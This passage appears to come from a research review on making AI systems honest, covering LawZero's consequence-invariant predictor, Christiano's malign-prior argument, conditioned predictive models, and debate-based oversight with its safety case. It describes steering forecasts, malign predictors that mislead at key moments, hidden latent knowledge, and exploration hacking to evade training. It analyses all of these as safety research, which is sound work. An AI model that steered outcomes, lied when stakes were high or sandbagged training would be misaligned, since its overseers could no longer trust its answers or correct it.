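Invariance does not imply honesty, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant. A network with random settings, meanwhile, almost certainly isn't invariant. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be invariant, rather than the predictor at each step. The objective must give a predictor and its reshuffled version the same score, and each training update must treat the two alike. Suppose an objective gave one of two equally accurate predictors a higher score because it made heads more likely. After heads and tails were swapped, an invariant objective would still give that predictor the higher score, even though it would now be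 making tails more likely. So an objective that rewards outcomes in this way can't be invariant.

### A forecast that steers

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Before each step, the predictor outputs a probability that the marker will go right. That probability then becomes the actual chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is therefore perfectly accurate, so requiring accuracy can't prevent the predictor from steering the marker.

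A predictor could use this freedom to move the marker to +10. It would announce 75% whenever the marker was left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would be correct. Starting at 0, the marker would reach +10 after 20 steps on average and then hover around it.

Now swap left and right. This reflects the number line around 0 and turns a 75% forecast of a step to the right into a 75% forecast of a step to the left. The authors assume a prior that considers both versions equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

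Q(right at position *z*) = 1 − Q(right at position −*z*)

So its forecasts at −5 and +5 must add up to 100%, and its forecast at 0 must be 50%.

| Position of the marker | Chance of a step right when steering toward +10 | Chance of a step right when steering toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| +5 | 75% | 25% |
| Invariant? | No | Yes |

Consequence-invariance rules out a predictor that steers toward +10 from every point on the line, but it allows one that steers toward 0, because reflection doesn't move 0. It also allows a predictor to steer toward +10 from the right half of the line, provided it steers toward −10 from the left half.

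More symmetry gives more protection. If the positions form a ring and the marker starts from a random one, all positions are equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them. The real world has fewer symmetries that anyone can state. Operators shutting the system down and operators leaving it running are not symmetric outcomes, so the formal property may give little protection for the outcomes that worry people most. Bengio and colleagues call the number of usable symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyze it. They also admit that checking a system for invariance from its behavior is hard.

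### Which accuracy claims have proofs

Unjustified confidence is the error that matters most for a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *epistemically cautious* if such errors become vanishingly rare as training continues. For a tolerance ρ (rho), an answer counts as a failure if Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or if Q is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, an answer fails if it is above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

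The proof that the predictor is cautious depends heavily on one assumption. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the predictor and the posterior. The assumption is that, on the questions people ask after release, the share of answers with a gap larger than any fixed size shrinks to zero, so the share of failures does too. This assumes away the problem of distribution shift, which was the main reason to doubt that good scores in training would carry over. Even if the assumption holds, a few overconfident answers may remain, possibly on important questions.

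| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The predictor is epistemically cautious | Proved if it converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| It becomes accurate about statements that follow from the data | Proved with enough computing power and informative data |
| It converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Hidden facts play a central part in explaining what people say | Assumed, with an informal argument |
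| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument |

Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio asks about the posterior itself. Nobody can know today whether an accident will happen next year, but the prior and the data already determine whether its posterior probability is below 5%. With enough computing power, the predictor could calculate this like any other mathematical fact. He concludes that the system may withhold some knowledge, but that we can trust it when it is confident. If it gives no confident answer about whether an action is harmful, people should refuse the action.

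The guardrail rule in the 2026 paper doesn't always do this. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 60% if the system releases an answer and 1% if it doesn't. A predictor that hasn't worked this out might estimate 20% in both cases. Neither estimate is confident enough to count as a failure at ρ = 0.1, but their difference is zero, so the rule releases the answer. A fixed ceiling on the probability of harm, set below 20%, would have blocked it. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but the system would have to detect that it is uncertain.

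### Whether "X is true" means what it seems to mean

Since most records report what people said, "X is true" might come to mean something like "well-informed people would agree that X". This meaning would also explain why many different people say X. It would differ from the truth only where well-informed people are wrong, just as the human simulator fails when someone fools the camera.

Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually explain more than opinions do. For example, one property of a chemical can explain lab reports, patents and complaints in several languages. Facts also have to be consistent with one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be true. The predictor also uses the same words for measured facts and for people's claims about them, so a hidden meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations and measurements.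 They expect the ordinary meaning to compress the data best.

Christiano's count of bits is a reason for doubt. It favored the human simulator until he added guesses about how a dictionary could save at least as many bits as it takes to describe. LawZero makes a similar argument, also without proof, that the ordinary meaning takes few bits to describe because the words are shared. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said the hidden variables' meanings might drift. He has arguments that they shouldn't, but said he could not completely rule it out and suggested designing tests for it.

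Bengio and colleagues also point to the language skills of existing models, but these skills don't reliably include distinguishing belief from fact. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) used 500 true statements and 500 false ones. In the basic test, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The researchers tried 18 verbs and phrases, including "believe", "am certain" and "was told". Depending on the wording, the models' accuracy ranged from 50 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones to 14 points lower. The study didn't test contextualized training, which might well fix the problem, but it suggests that a model can write fluently without reliably distinguishing belief from fact.

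### Moral claims and the meaning of harm

Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking sides by recording that a certain person said it, which is true on either view. They promise accuracy only for claims with a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the predictor will discover moral truths.

Contextualization can record the sentence "torture is wrong" neutrally, but someone still has to decide whether the predictor should treat it as a claim. If it is a claim, the design requires a hidden variable for its truth. If it only expresses a feeling, like "Red is the best color", there is no truth value to ask about.

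The guardrail can avoid the issue if designers define H in concrete terms, such as a certain number of deaths. Bengio thinks that society should decide what counts as harm, preferably through democracy. When the wording is vague, the predictor is supposed to consider several readings, and any reading under which an action is harmful raises the estimated risk. Critics of an earlier version of the plan objected that this only moves the difficulty. A system that gives weight to every conceivable notion of harm will be safe but will never allow anything. One of these notions might be "harm occurs whenever people don't understand what is going on", which would block the most useful answers. Narrowing the list without losing the right notion may be about as hard as specifying harm.

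### Posteriors too large to compute

LawZero wants a posterior over every statement that people can express in a language, which Bengio and colleagues agree cannot be calculated exactly. Even a hundred yes-or-no variables can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. Their guarantees describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and in the meantime they would use safety margins. If the predictor's error is at most two percentage points, an answer of 3% means that the posterior is no higher than 5%. However, finding the size of the error requires comparing the predictor with a posterior that nobody can compute. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

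Some critics doubt that a better approximation of the posterior would add much to training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they disagree, which takes less compute. They regard each network as roughly a sample from the posterior. If the posterior probability that an action is harmful is 1%, there is about a 95% chance that none of five such networks will flag it. Defenders of LawZero's approach consider this a good reason to want the full posterior, since the alarm threshold could then be set at any probability. The critics answer that at such low thresholds, some hypothesis will nearly always predict harm, so the system would hardly ever act.

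### Knowledge that stays inside the network

ARC and LawZero disagree most clearly about a network that has computed something but doesn't report it. Suppose a network's internal calculations show that a thief has replaced the diamond, but it gives a 50% chance that the diamond is in the vault. This answer is dishonest by ARC's standard but an approximation error by LawZero's, which compares the answer with the posterior rather than with what the network has computed. The answer also doesn't count against epistemic caution, because 50% is not a confident answer.

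Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring explanations in words. The Explainer must list the statements a prediction relies on, and the final answer uses the predictor's probabilities for them. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion makes the probabilities inconsistent, which J penalizes. If the predictor has inferred that someone is deceiving the owners, and can express this in words, the inference should appear in the explanations, where people can check it.

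The authors concede that some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words, and that eliciting latent knowledge remains partly unsolved. A network might therefore give coherent explanations while steering its most important answers. They think such a network would have to err in a coordinated way on many questions, and they argue separately that training is very unlikely to produce one. They conclude that safety doesn't require a complete solution.

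Critics have replied that a network trained to match a Bayesian posterior is no easier to interpret than any other large network. It could give cautious answers throughout training and confident false ones later. When it says that a plan is safe for reasons nobody understands, people need a way to tell a correct answer from a lie, and the critics see nothing in Bayesian training that provides one. LawZero's best answer is that the posterior also covers the later questions, so a lie would increase J. That would help only if training can measure J on questions whose answers people don't know.

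### Experiments so far

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published an experiment that trains a model on contextualized data. Its online list of research, which is incomplete, includes one experimental study, which tested whether language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often detected them perfectly. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the study doesn't test the new kind of predictor.

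Bengio and colleagues propose several tests that others could run. One is to ask both whether a statement is true and whether someone made it, and check that the answers differ when they should. Another is to check that the predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated. A third is to ask factual questions on topics where the training data contained almost only claims.

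Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is underway and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

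## Accurate, non-malign prediction in place of honesty

Under LawZero's definition, a predictor that matches the posterior is honest even if that posterior favors explanations that predict well for a while and then err in someone's interest. A reply to *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* starts from this kind of danger and proposes benign prediction as the target instead of honesty.

The reply appears to be by Paul Christiano and to date from 2017. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post from the same circle of researchers, credits its main technical point to "Paul".

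### Predicting a typed number

Suppose a system predicts what a certain person would say if asked. We can define its target, without a theory of belief or truth, as the number the person types into a particular program. A random number generator decides which questions go to the person. For each remaining question, the system predicts what the person would have typed if the generator had picked it.

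The generator keeps the "if" from skewing the prediction, because its choice of question 4,817 isn't evidence about anything else in the world. If the system learned instead that somebody was worried enough to ask about the vault, that might suggest something had happened to the diamond.

This approach deliberately aims for what ARC calls the human simulator, a system that predicts how a person would answer. To get answers that go beyond what that person knows, the system has to predict someone better placed to answer. *Some problems with making induction benign* gives the example of predicting today what a human will conclude after thinking in a sealed room for a year.

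Christiano wants the system to keep making accurate predictions under a "common sense" picture of reality, which is difficult to ensure. A system that believed it was in a simulation might expect the simulation's owners to alter the typed number at some important moment. It would then predict the altered number, which would be the correct prediction given its beliefs.

### Weighing every program

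The debate about where such beliefs could come from uses an idealized predictor that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that outputs a string of bits and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The *universal prior* of a string *x*, in the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

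M(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

After seeing *x*, the predictor gives the next bit *b* a probability of M(*x* followed by *b*) / M(*x*). If the only programs that fit the data so far are a 10-bit one that outputs 1 next and a 12-bit one that outputs 0, the shorter one has four times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 80%.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that if a program of K bits generates the data, this predictor makes at most a constant multiple of K wrong guesses. Whenever the favored bit turns out wrong, the programs that predicted it drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. The true program never drops out, so the total weight can't fall below that program's weight of 2^−K. Since the total starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most K times.

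Solomonoff prediction faces two objections. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, so each language has its own universal prior. Second, no computer can calculate any of these priors exactly. Defenders answer that the different priors converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that, even so, the approach does not provide a universal prior on which to base science or AI.

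### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior is *malign*. His argument starts with an AI that uses this prior to predict what a camera will record, and people who base important decisions on the predictions.

1. The ordinary explanation of the data is fairly long. It has to specify the laws of physics, pick out one camera from everything in the universe, and say how the camera turns light into bits.
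2. Some very short programs run whole universes. Christiano expects that even a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with two to four internal states could do it. In some of these universes life evolves and spreads.
3. The inhabitants work out their physics and notice how short a program it would make. They realize that anyone who uses a universal prior is giving their universe considerable weight, so whatever it outputs could influence decisions elsewhere.
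4. They study which civilizations would use such a prior, and for what. As Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, they should look for users whose version of the prior makes the inhabitants' own universe short to describe.
5. They predict the data that one of these users would see, and write it wherever a simple rule for reading bits out of their universe might look.
6. Their predictions are accurate until a decision they care about depends on the next one. Then they write something else.

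The inhabitants also need to describe the camera, so it may be unclear why their program would be shorter. Christiano answers that they consider only data on which somebody will base an important decision. If one stream of data in a quadrillion qualifies, ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. He also thinks the inhabitants' motivation adds little to the program's length. If there is a 1% chance that they attempt this, it adds only 7 bits. With invented figures for everything else, the comparison might look like this.

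| What the program has to specify | Ordinary explanation | Universe with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| A rule for reading the inhabitants' signal | none | 30 bits |
| That the inhabitants attempt it | none | 7 bits |
| This camera's data | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| Total | 300 bits | 287 bits |

A lead of 13 bits gives the malign program about 8,000 times the weight of the ordinary one. But nobody knows the real figures, and if the rule for reading the signal took 50 bits instead of 30, the ordinary program would have 128 times the weight of the malign one.

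Christiano also argues that more data would help the reasoners. A predictor that knows how common each stream is gets the best possible expected log score, averaged over all the streams used for important decisions. The reasoners are trying to reproduce that distribution of streams, so proper scoring would reward them for doing it well.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without universal priors. In his example, humanity asks an oracle whether its president will, in ten years, approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to their demands. War looks better by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and probably outnumber the real ones, and that whoever runs them probably has values closer to the aliens'. It expects to see the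 president approve of surrender, because the simulators would arrange that, so it recommends surrender and in doing so reports exactly what it believes.

### Could the reasoners succeed?

One objection is that the inhabitants cannot see what their program outputs. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a machine with 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings. That allows about 10³⁸ combinations, and nothing inside the simulated world is evidence for one over another, so intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants choose. Christiano replied that the ordinary explanation has the same problem. Few rules for reading bits out of a universe would pick out one camera on Earth, and the camera's makers did nothing to make that more likely, whereas the inhabitants can improve their odds by building enormous signals and using many channels at once. This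 seems the right comparison, but neither side has calculated it, and a difference of twenty bits would reverse the result in the table.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior can't be computed, so the inhabitants of a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favor programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe containing further simulated universes is extremely slow. So the inhabitants can influence only the ideal prior, which they can't reason about well.

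A commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. That is true, but another commenter pointed out that the other nine are guessing too. Nostalgebraist also doubted that small errors stay small when each simulated predictor contains cruder predictors of its own. The exchange narrowed the question to whether a malign program can predict more efficiently than the rest of the system that contains it, which it must do to gain influence. No malign program could gain influence in a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing power, but real systems don't use theirs that well.

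A program that keeps misleading people soon loses its weight, but the guarantee limits only the number of errors, not their importance. If the ordinary explanation is 300 bits long, the guarantee allows up to 300 wrong guesses. In the table's example, the ordinary explanation has about 0.01% of the combined weight until the malign program first errs. That program might then lose its weight, but people would already have acted on its answer, and other malign programs may mislead people later.

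Cole Wyeth (2025) used to think that the universal prior would be right to take simulations seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he identifies a mistake in the prior, which is that it leaves out the fact that something inside the universe is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data could come from the middle of a star, so the ordinary explanation needs extra bits to place the source on an inhabited planet. An explanation involving attackers who care only about decision makers doesn't need most of those bits.

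Wyeth still lists many obstacles for the attackers. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. They must have a lot of computing power, care a great deal about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival attackers. Moments worth waiting for also become rarer, because the number of short descriptions that can pick them out is limited. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that nobody will intervene, though this might take many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggested that simulators could slow the learning by stopping each simulation after they interfere and starting again from an untouched copy. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

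Matolcsi's own remedy is to weight probabilities by importance instead of asking for probabilities alone. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that we are in a simulation that takes little compute, but our decision matters a million times more if we are not. The real case then counts about a thousand times as much as the simulated one, and we should act as though the world is real. This is sensible advice for a person, but to build it into a predictor, somebody must specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. *Some problems with making induction benign* is pessimistic about such weighting, because attackers could exploit any mistake in it.

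Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the real world soon, and Wyeth isn't sure the question has any bearing on alignment. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, has no entry later than Wyeth's. Even if language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, a network that answers in seconds can't simulate a universe. It could still reason about simulators in a few sentences, as Matolcsi's oracle does, so limits on computation rule out the strangest version of the problem but not a milder one.

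### Keeping only the useful part

Christiano's reply also sketches a reason for hope, which is that a malign model has to work out the correct prediction before deciding whether to give it. If we could keep that part of its reasoning and discard the rest, we would have a model that only predicts. It might not be exactly what people wanted, but its errors would not serve a goal.

Training might favor a non-malign predictor by itself if every step of computation required its own parameter, as in Christiano's example of a fully connected neural network. Suppose finding the right answer takes 1,000 steps and deciding whether it is time to lie takes 50 more. A model that only predicts needs 1,000 parameters and one that also schemes needs 1,050, so a preference for simplicity favors the first.

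The argument fails for programs with loops. A short program can run for a trillion steps, so the extra scheming may add nothing to its length. A program that runs only the useful part may even be longer, because it has to specify where in those trillion steps that part is. Networks that reuse the same weights are somewhere in between. *Some problems with making induction benign* says that a large enough convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights all over an image, has the same problem as Solomonoff's predictor. Today's language models also reuse the same weights at every position in a text and again for each new word, so the simple version of the argument doesn't cover them.

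### The same obstacle in agent foundations

Christiano thought that researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners, would need an argument of this kind too. One of their main results is *logical induction*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016. It is a theory of how reasoners with limited computation can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

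A logical inductor works like a betting market. Its traders are computer programs that buy and sell tickets, each worth a dollar if a certain statement is true, and the price of a ticket is the statement's probability. The theory requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, which makes the prices good in the long run. But a trader that got rich by predicting well could spend its money to push one price the wrong way when people are about to rely on it. The theory allows this because the trader would lose money, and the theory only rules out traders that win too much.

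Agent foundations also studies *embedded* agents, which are part of the world they model. Solomonoff's predictor ignores its own embeddedness, and Wyeth's diagnosis suggests the obvious repair of telling the predictor that it is a machine inside the universe. *Some problems with making induction benign* explains why that may not be enough. Suppose aliens guess the data that humans will feed to their predictor, build many copies of the predictor, and feed them the same data followed by a manipulative message. Most predictors that have received this data then belong to aliens, so a predictor that estimates where it probably is should predict the message.

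Teaching the predictor to recognize simulations wouldn't help much, because the aliens could use real planets as zoos. One commenter proposed giving the predictor its own source code, which would add few bits and make "wherever this code is running" a short description of its location. That would make the ordinary explanation more competitive, but the predictor would still have to choose among the places where the code runs. Research on embedded prediction continues with *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents. It includes the standard result that a universal mixture predicts well after enough data from a computable source. Like the market's guarantee, this result concerns the long run and doesn't protect a particular decision.

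### Choosing what to condition on

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume that we have a pure predictor and ask how to use it safely without reading its beliefs. They agree that it would be dangerous to let such a model choose plans, as in ARC's vault. But people could use it for other tasks, such as predicting what human researchers would write.

They compare a language model's training data to footage from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet, and the model predicts what the camera will record. A prompt *conditions* the model on an observation, so the model predicts what comes next given that the prompt's text exists. People can condition the model only on something the camera could record, such as a report that the diamond is in the vault, and not on the fact that the diamond is there.

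In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. A document that claims to solve the problem may be quite different from the model's best attempt at solving it.

Parody and fiction are the milder risks. A prompt for the definitive alignment textbook might produce an April Fools' joke. People can reduce this risk by adding observations to the prompt, for example that the text was still online weeks later and that named researchers had signed statements endorsing it. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest labeling all training text with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source. They advise developers never to include false labels in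 training, because a capable model might assign some probability to a label being false.

The most serious risk is that the model predicts the output of another AI. If people ask for an alignment paper from 2050, the most likely author may be an AI system, perhaps a malign one, and an accurate prediction would reproduce any manipulation that system would have put in its paper. Asking for a paper from today may be no safer. Suppose the chance that human researchers publish a complete solution this year is one in a million, and the chance that a hidden superintelligence publishes something that looks like one is one in 100,000. If the prompt presents such a paper as real, the odds are ten to one that the superintelligence wrote it. More impressive requests can make this worse. It would be less of a problem if the model instead imagined a world in which human research was further along.

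Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend predicting humans who work without advanced AI, and they expect the approach to be safe only up to slightly superhuman ability. They also require that the model treat its "camera" as a fixed physical process. This is close to Christiano's condition about common sense, since a model that treated its data as coming from a simulation could predict almost anything. They think training on text alone is relatively unlikely to produce a model that only pretends to be a predictor, and they hope that tools for examining models' internals can provide the remaining assurance.

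Later work has developed parts of the plan. LawZero has taken the labeling idea much further with its contextualized records. Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later studied scoring rules for predictors whose forecasts influence events. Others have discussed which characters a model learns from its training text, and whether different text could lead it to predict that AI systems will behave well. If it could, predicting an AI would be less dangerous than Hubinger and colleagues feared.

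Their picture fits a model best before developers train it further on human feedback. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that many models remain predictors after such training. If a model has stopped predicting documents and started pursuing high ratings, a carefully chosen prompt no longer determines whose words it will produce.

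## Training for honesty through debate and other scalable oversight

Proponents of debate expect training to produce systems that pursue reward, so they try to design a game in which honest answers earn the most reward. They can design this game without defining what the model believes, but they also have to show that training leads to honest answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made this approach the starting point of the alignment agenda it published in May 2025. It chose honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action might cause harm. It also considers honesty easier to define precisely than other goals.

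*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty as "outputting correct answers". This describes truthfulness, and a system can be truthful without being honest. The institute acknowledges that debate currently targets correctness, and lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem. It hopes that such a definition would make the task easier, since a system can be honest about a question it lacks the resources to answer correctly.

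The institute wants an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human judgments, training time and network capacity. For debate, the specification is that at most a small share ε of answers are wrong. If ε is 1%, a system that gives 10,000 answers could get about 100 wrong. A capable system might be able to choose which answers it gets wrong, whereas standard theory treats such errors as random.

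### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge answers they could not judge unaided. One AI system answers a question and a second, equally capable one argues against the answer. They take turns until a judge with limited time picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The central claim is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, a debater facing a good opponent does best by telling the truth.

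*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system defends the function by tracing through it, and the opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. A person can quickly check which version the program uses without understanding the rest of the code.

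The same thing happens in a long calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems, and Alice claims that eight numbers add up to 54. She has to write down every running total.

| Number added | Correct running total | Alice's running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 7 | 34 | 44 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 44 | 54 |

Bob points to the line where Alice added 7. The judge sees that 27 + 7 is not 44 and rules for Bob, without adding up the rest. Alice could have put the mistake on another line, but she had to make one somewhere, because correct steps from the correct numbers lead to the correct total. If every line follows from the one before, Bob can't win with a false accusation, because any line he points to will pass the check.

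Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general version for calculations built from simple logical operations. For a calculation with *s* operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The log₂(*s*) bits identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three are that operation's two inputs and its output. The limit is about 23 bits for a million operations and about 43 for a trillion.

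The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong line. That is reasonable for a sum, which he can redo.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Now suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but they don't know its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. So he guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. When they get down to a single number for the judge to check, it almost certainly isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

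This is an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in experiments. They also affect related methods such as amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that work on parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty until someone solves this problem.

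One earlier solution requires Alice to write out her whole argument so that people could check every step. This leaves no step where an error could go unchecked, but a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Betting on the parts of an argument

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice's score goes up by the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right, and down by the same amount if she got it wrong. In the earlier rounds, Bob's error is measured by comparing his estimate for a claim with his estimates for its parts.

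In the prime number example, suppose the ten ranges look equally likely to contain the factor. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the judge could check a range immediately, Alice might pick one and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she would be right and earn 0.1, and the tenth time she would lose 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high would also earn her nothing on average. Bob has run the quick test, so he considers it very unlikely that the number is prime. She therefore loses most of an opening reward, which depends on how closely his first estimate agrees with her original claim.

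If Alice secretly knew where the factor was, she could beat these odds. The proof therefore gives Bob more computing power than Alice and lets him consult her strategy, so he can produce odds she can't reliably beat.

A different problem arises when Alice is honest, because Bob can be slightly too doubtful about every subclaim. If her argument needs all of them, small doubts can add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, because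 a 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong if no two errors ever occurred together.

The theorem assumes that a question can be broken down over *d* rounds into parts that human judgment can settle. It also assumes that some available version of Alice can answer the question and all the parts correctly, using a stable argument, on nearly all questions. Under these conditions,

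honest Alice's expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(*d*+1)

on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for every possible Alice there is a Bob who ensures that, averaged over questions,

Alice's expected reward ≤ (her share of correct answers) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η (eta) is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. So if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer nearly every question correctly. The second inequality doesn't need the assumption of stability. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right, so the game becomes less useful but still doesn't reward false claims. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, and the authors suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

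The rewards can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right earns about 0.0039 on average, and one who is wrong 10% of the time can earn about 0.0035 plus the margin. Training has to detect that difference even though individual rewards can be hundreds of times larger. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. This is a problem because arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, like the drug studies, tend to be the most stable.

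An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### From a good game to a safe deployment

A theorem about a game doesn't by itself establish anything about a particular trained model. Buhl and colleagues set out the missing steps as a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacenter. The argument has four premises.

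| Premise | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the game about as well as possible | A proof that good players exist, signs that training has leveled off, and evidence that the model has explored enough | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence about exploration |
| Good play means few wrong answers | Proofs about the game and tests of human judges | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, and systematic human errors |
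| The error rate stays low in use | Debates about the agent's real work, with regular retraining | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | The offline datacenter, regular resets, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes | Subtle errors may add up over time |

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model might avoid certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them, a strategy called *exploration hacking*. Its rewards would level off and training would appear complete, even though much better debating was possible.

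Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for exploration hacking. For example, developers could hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. But they call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap, and strongly expect that filling it will take new methods for examining a model's internals. Debate therefore still depends partly on finding out what goes on inside a model, though its proponents have narrowed the question to whether the model is passing up reward, which is easier to define than whether it is scheming.

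Buhl and colleagues connect good play with truth by imagining an enormous debate in which people hear every argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one path, but skilled debaters choose their path by anticipating the others, so its result should match that of the full debate. The full debate also has to reach the truth, and it might not for several reasons. People may share a bias. Alice might change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against this. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work, may be hard to defend step by step. Similarly, in ARC's vault example, even honest assistants might be unable to explain some tampering to the owners.

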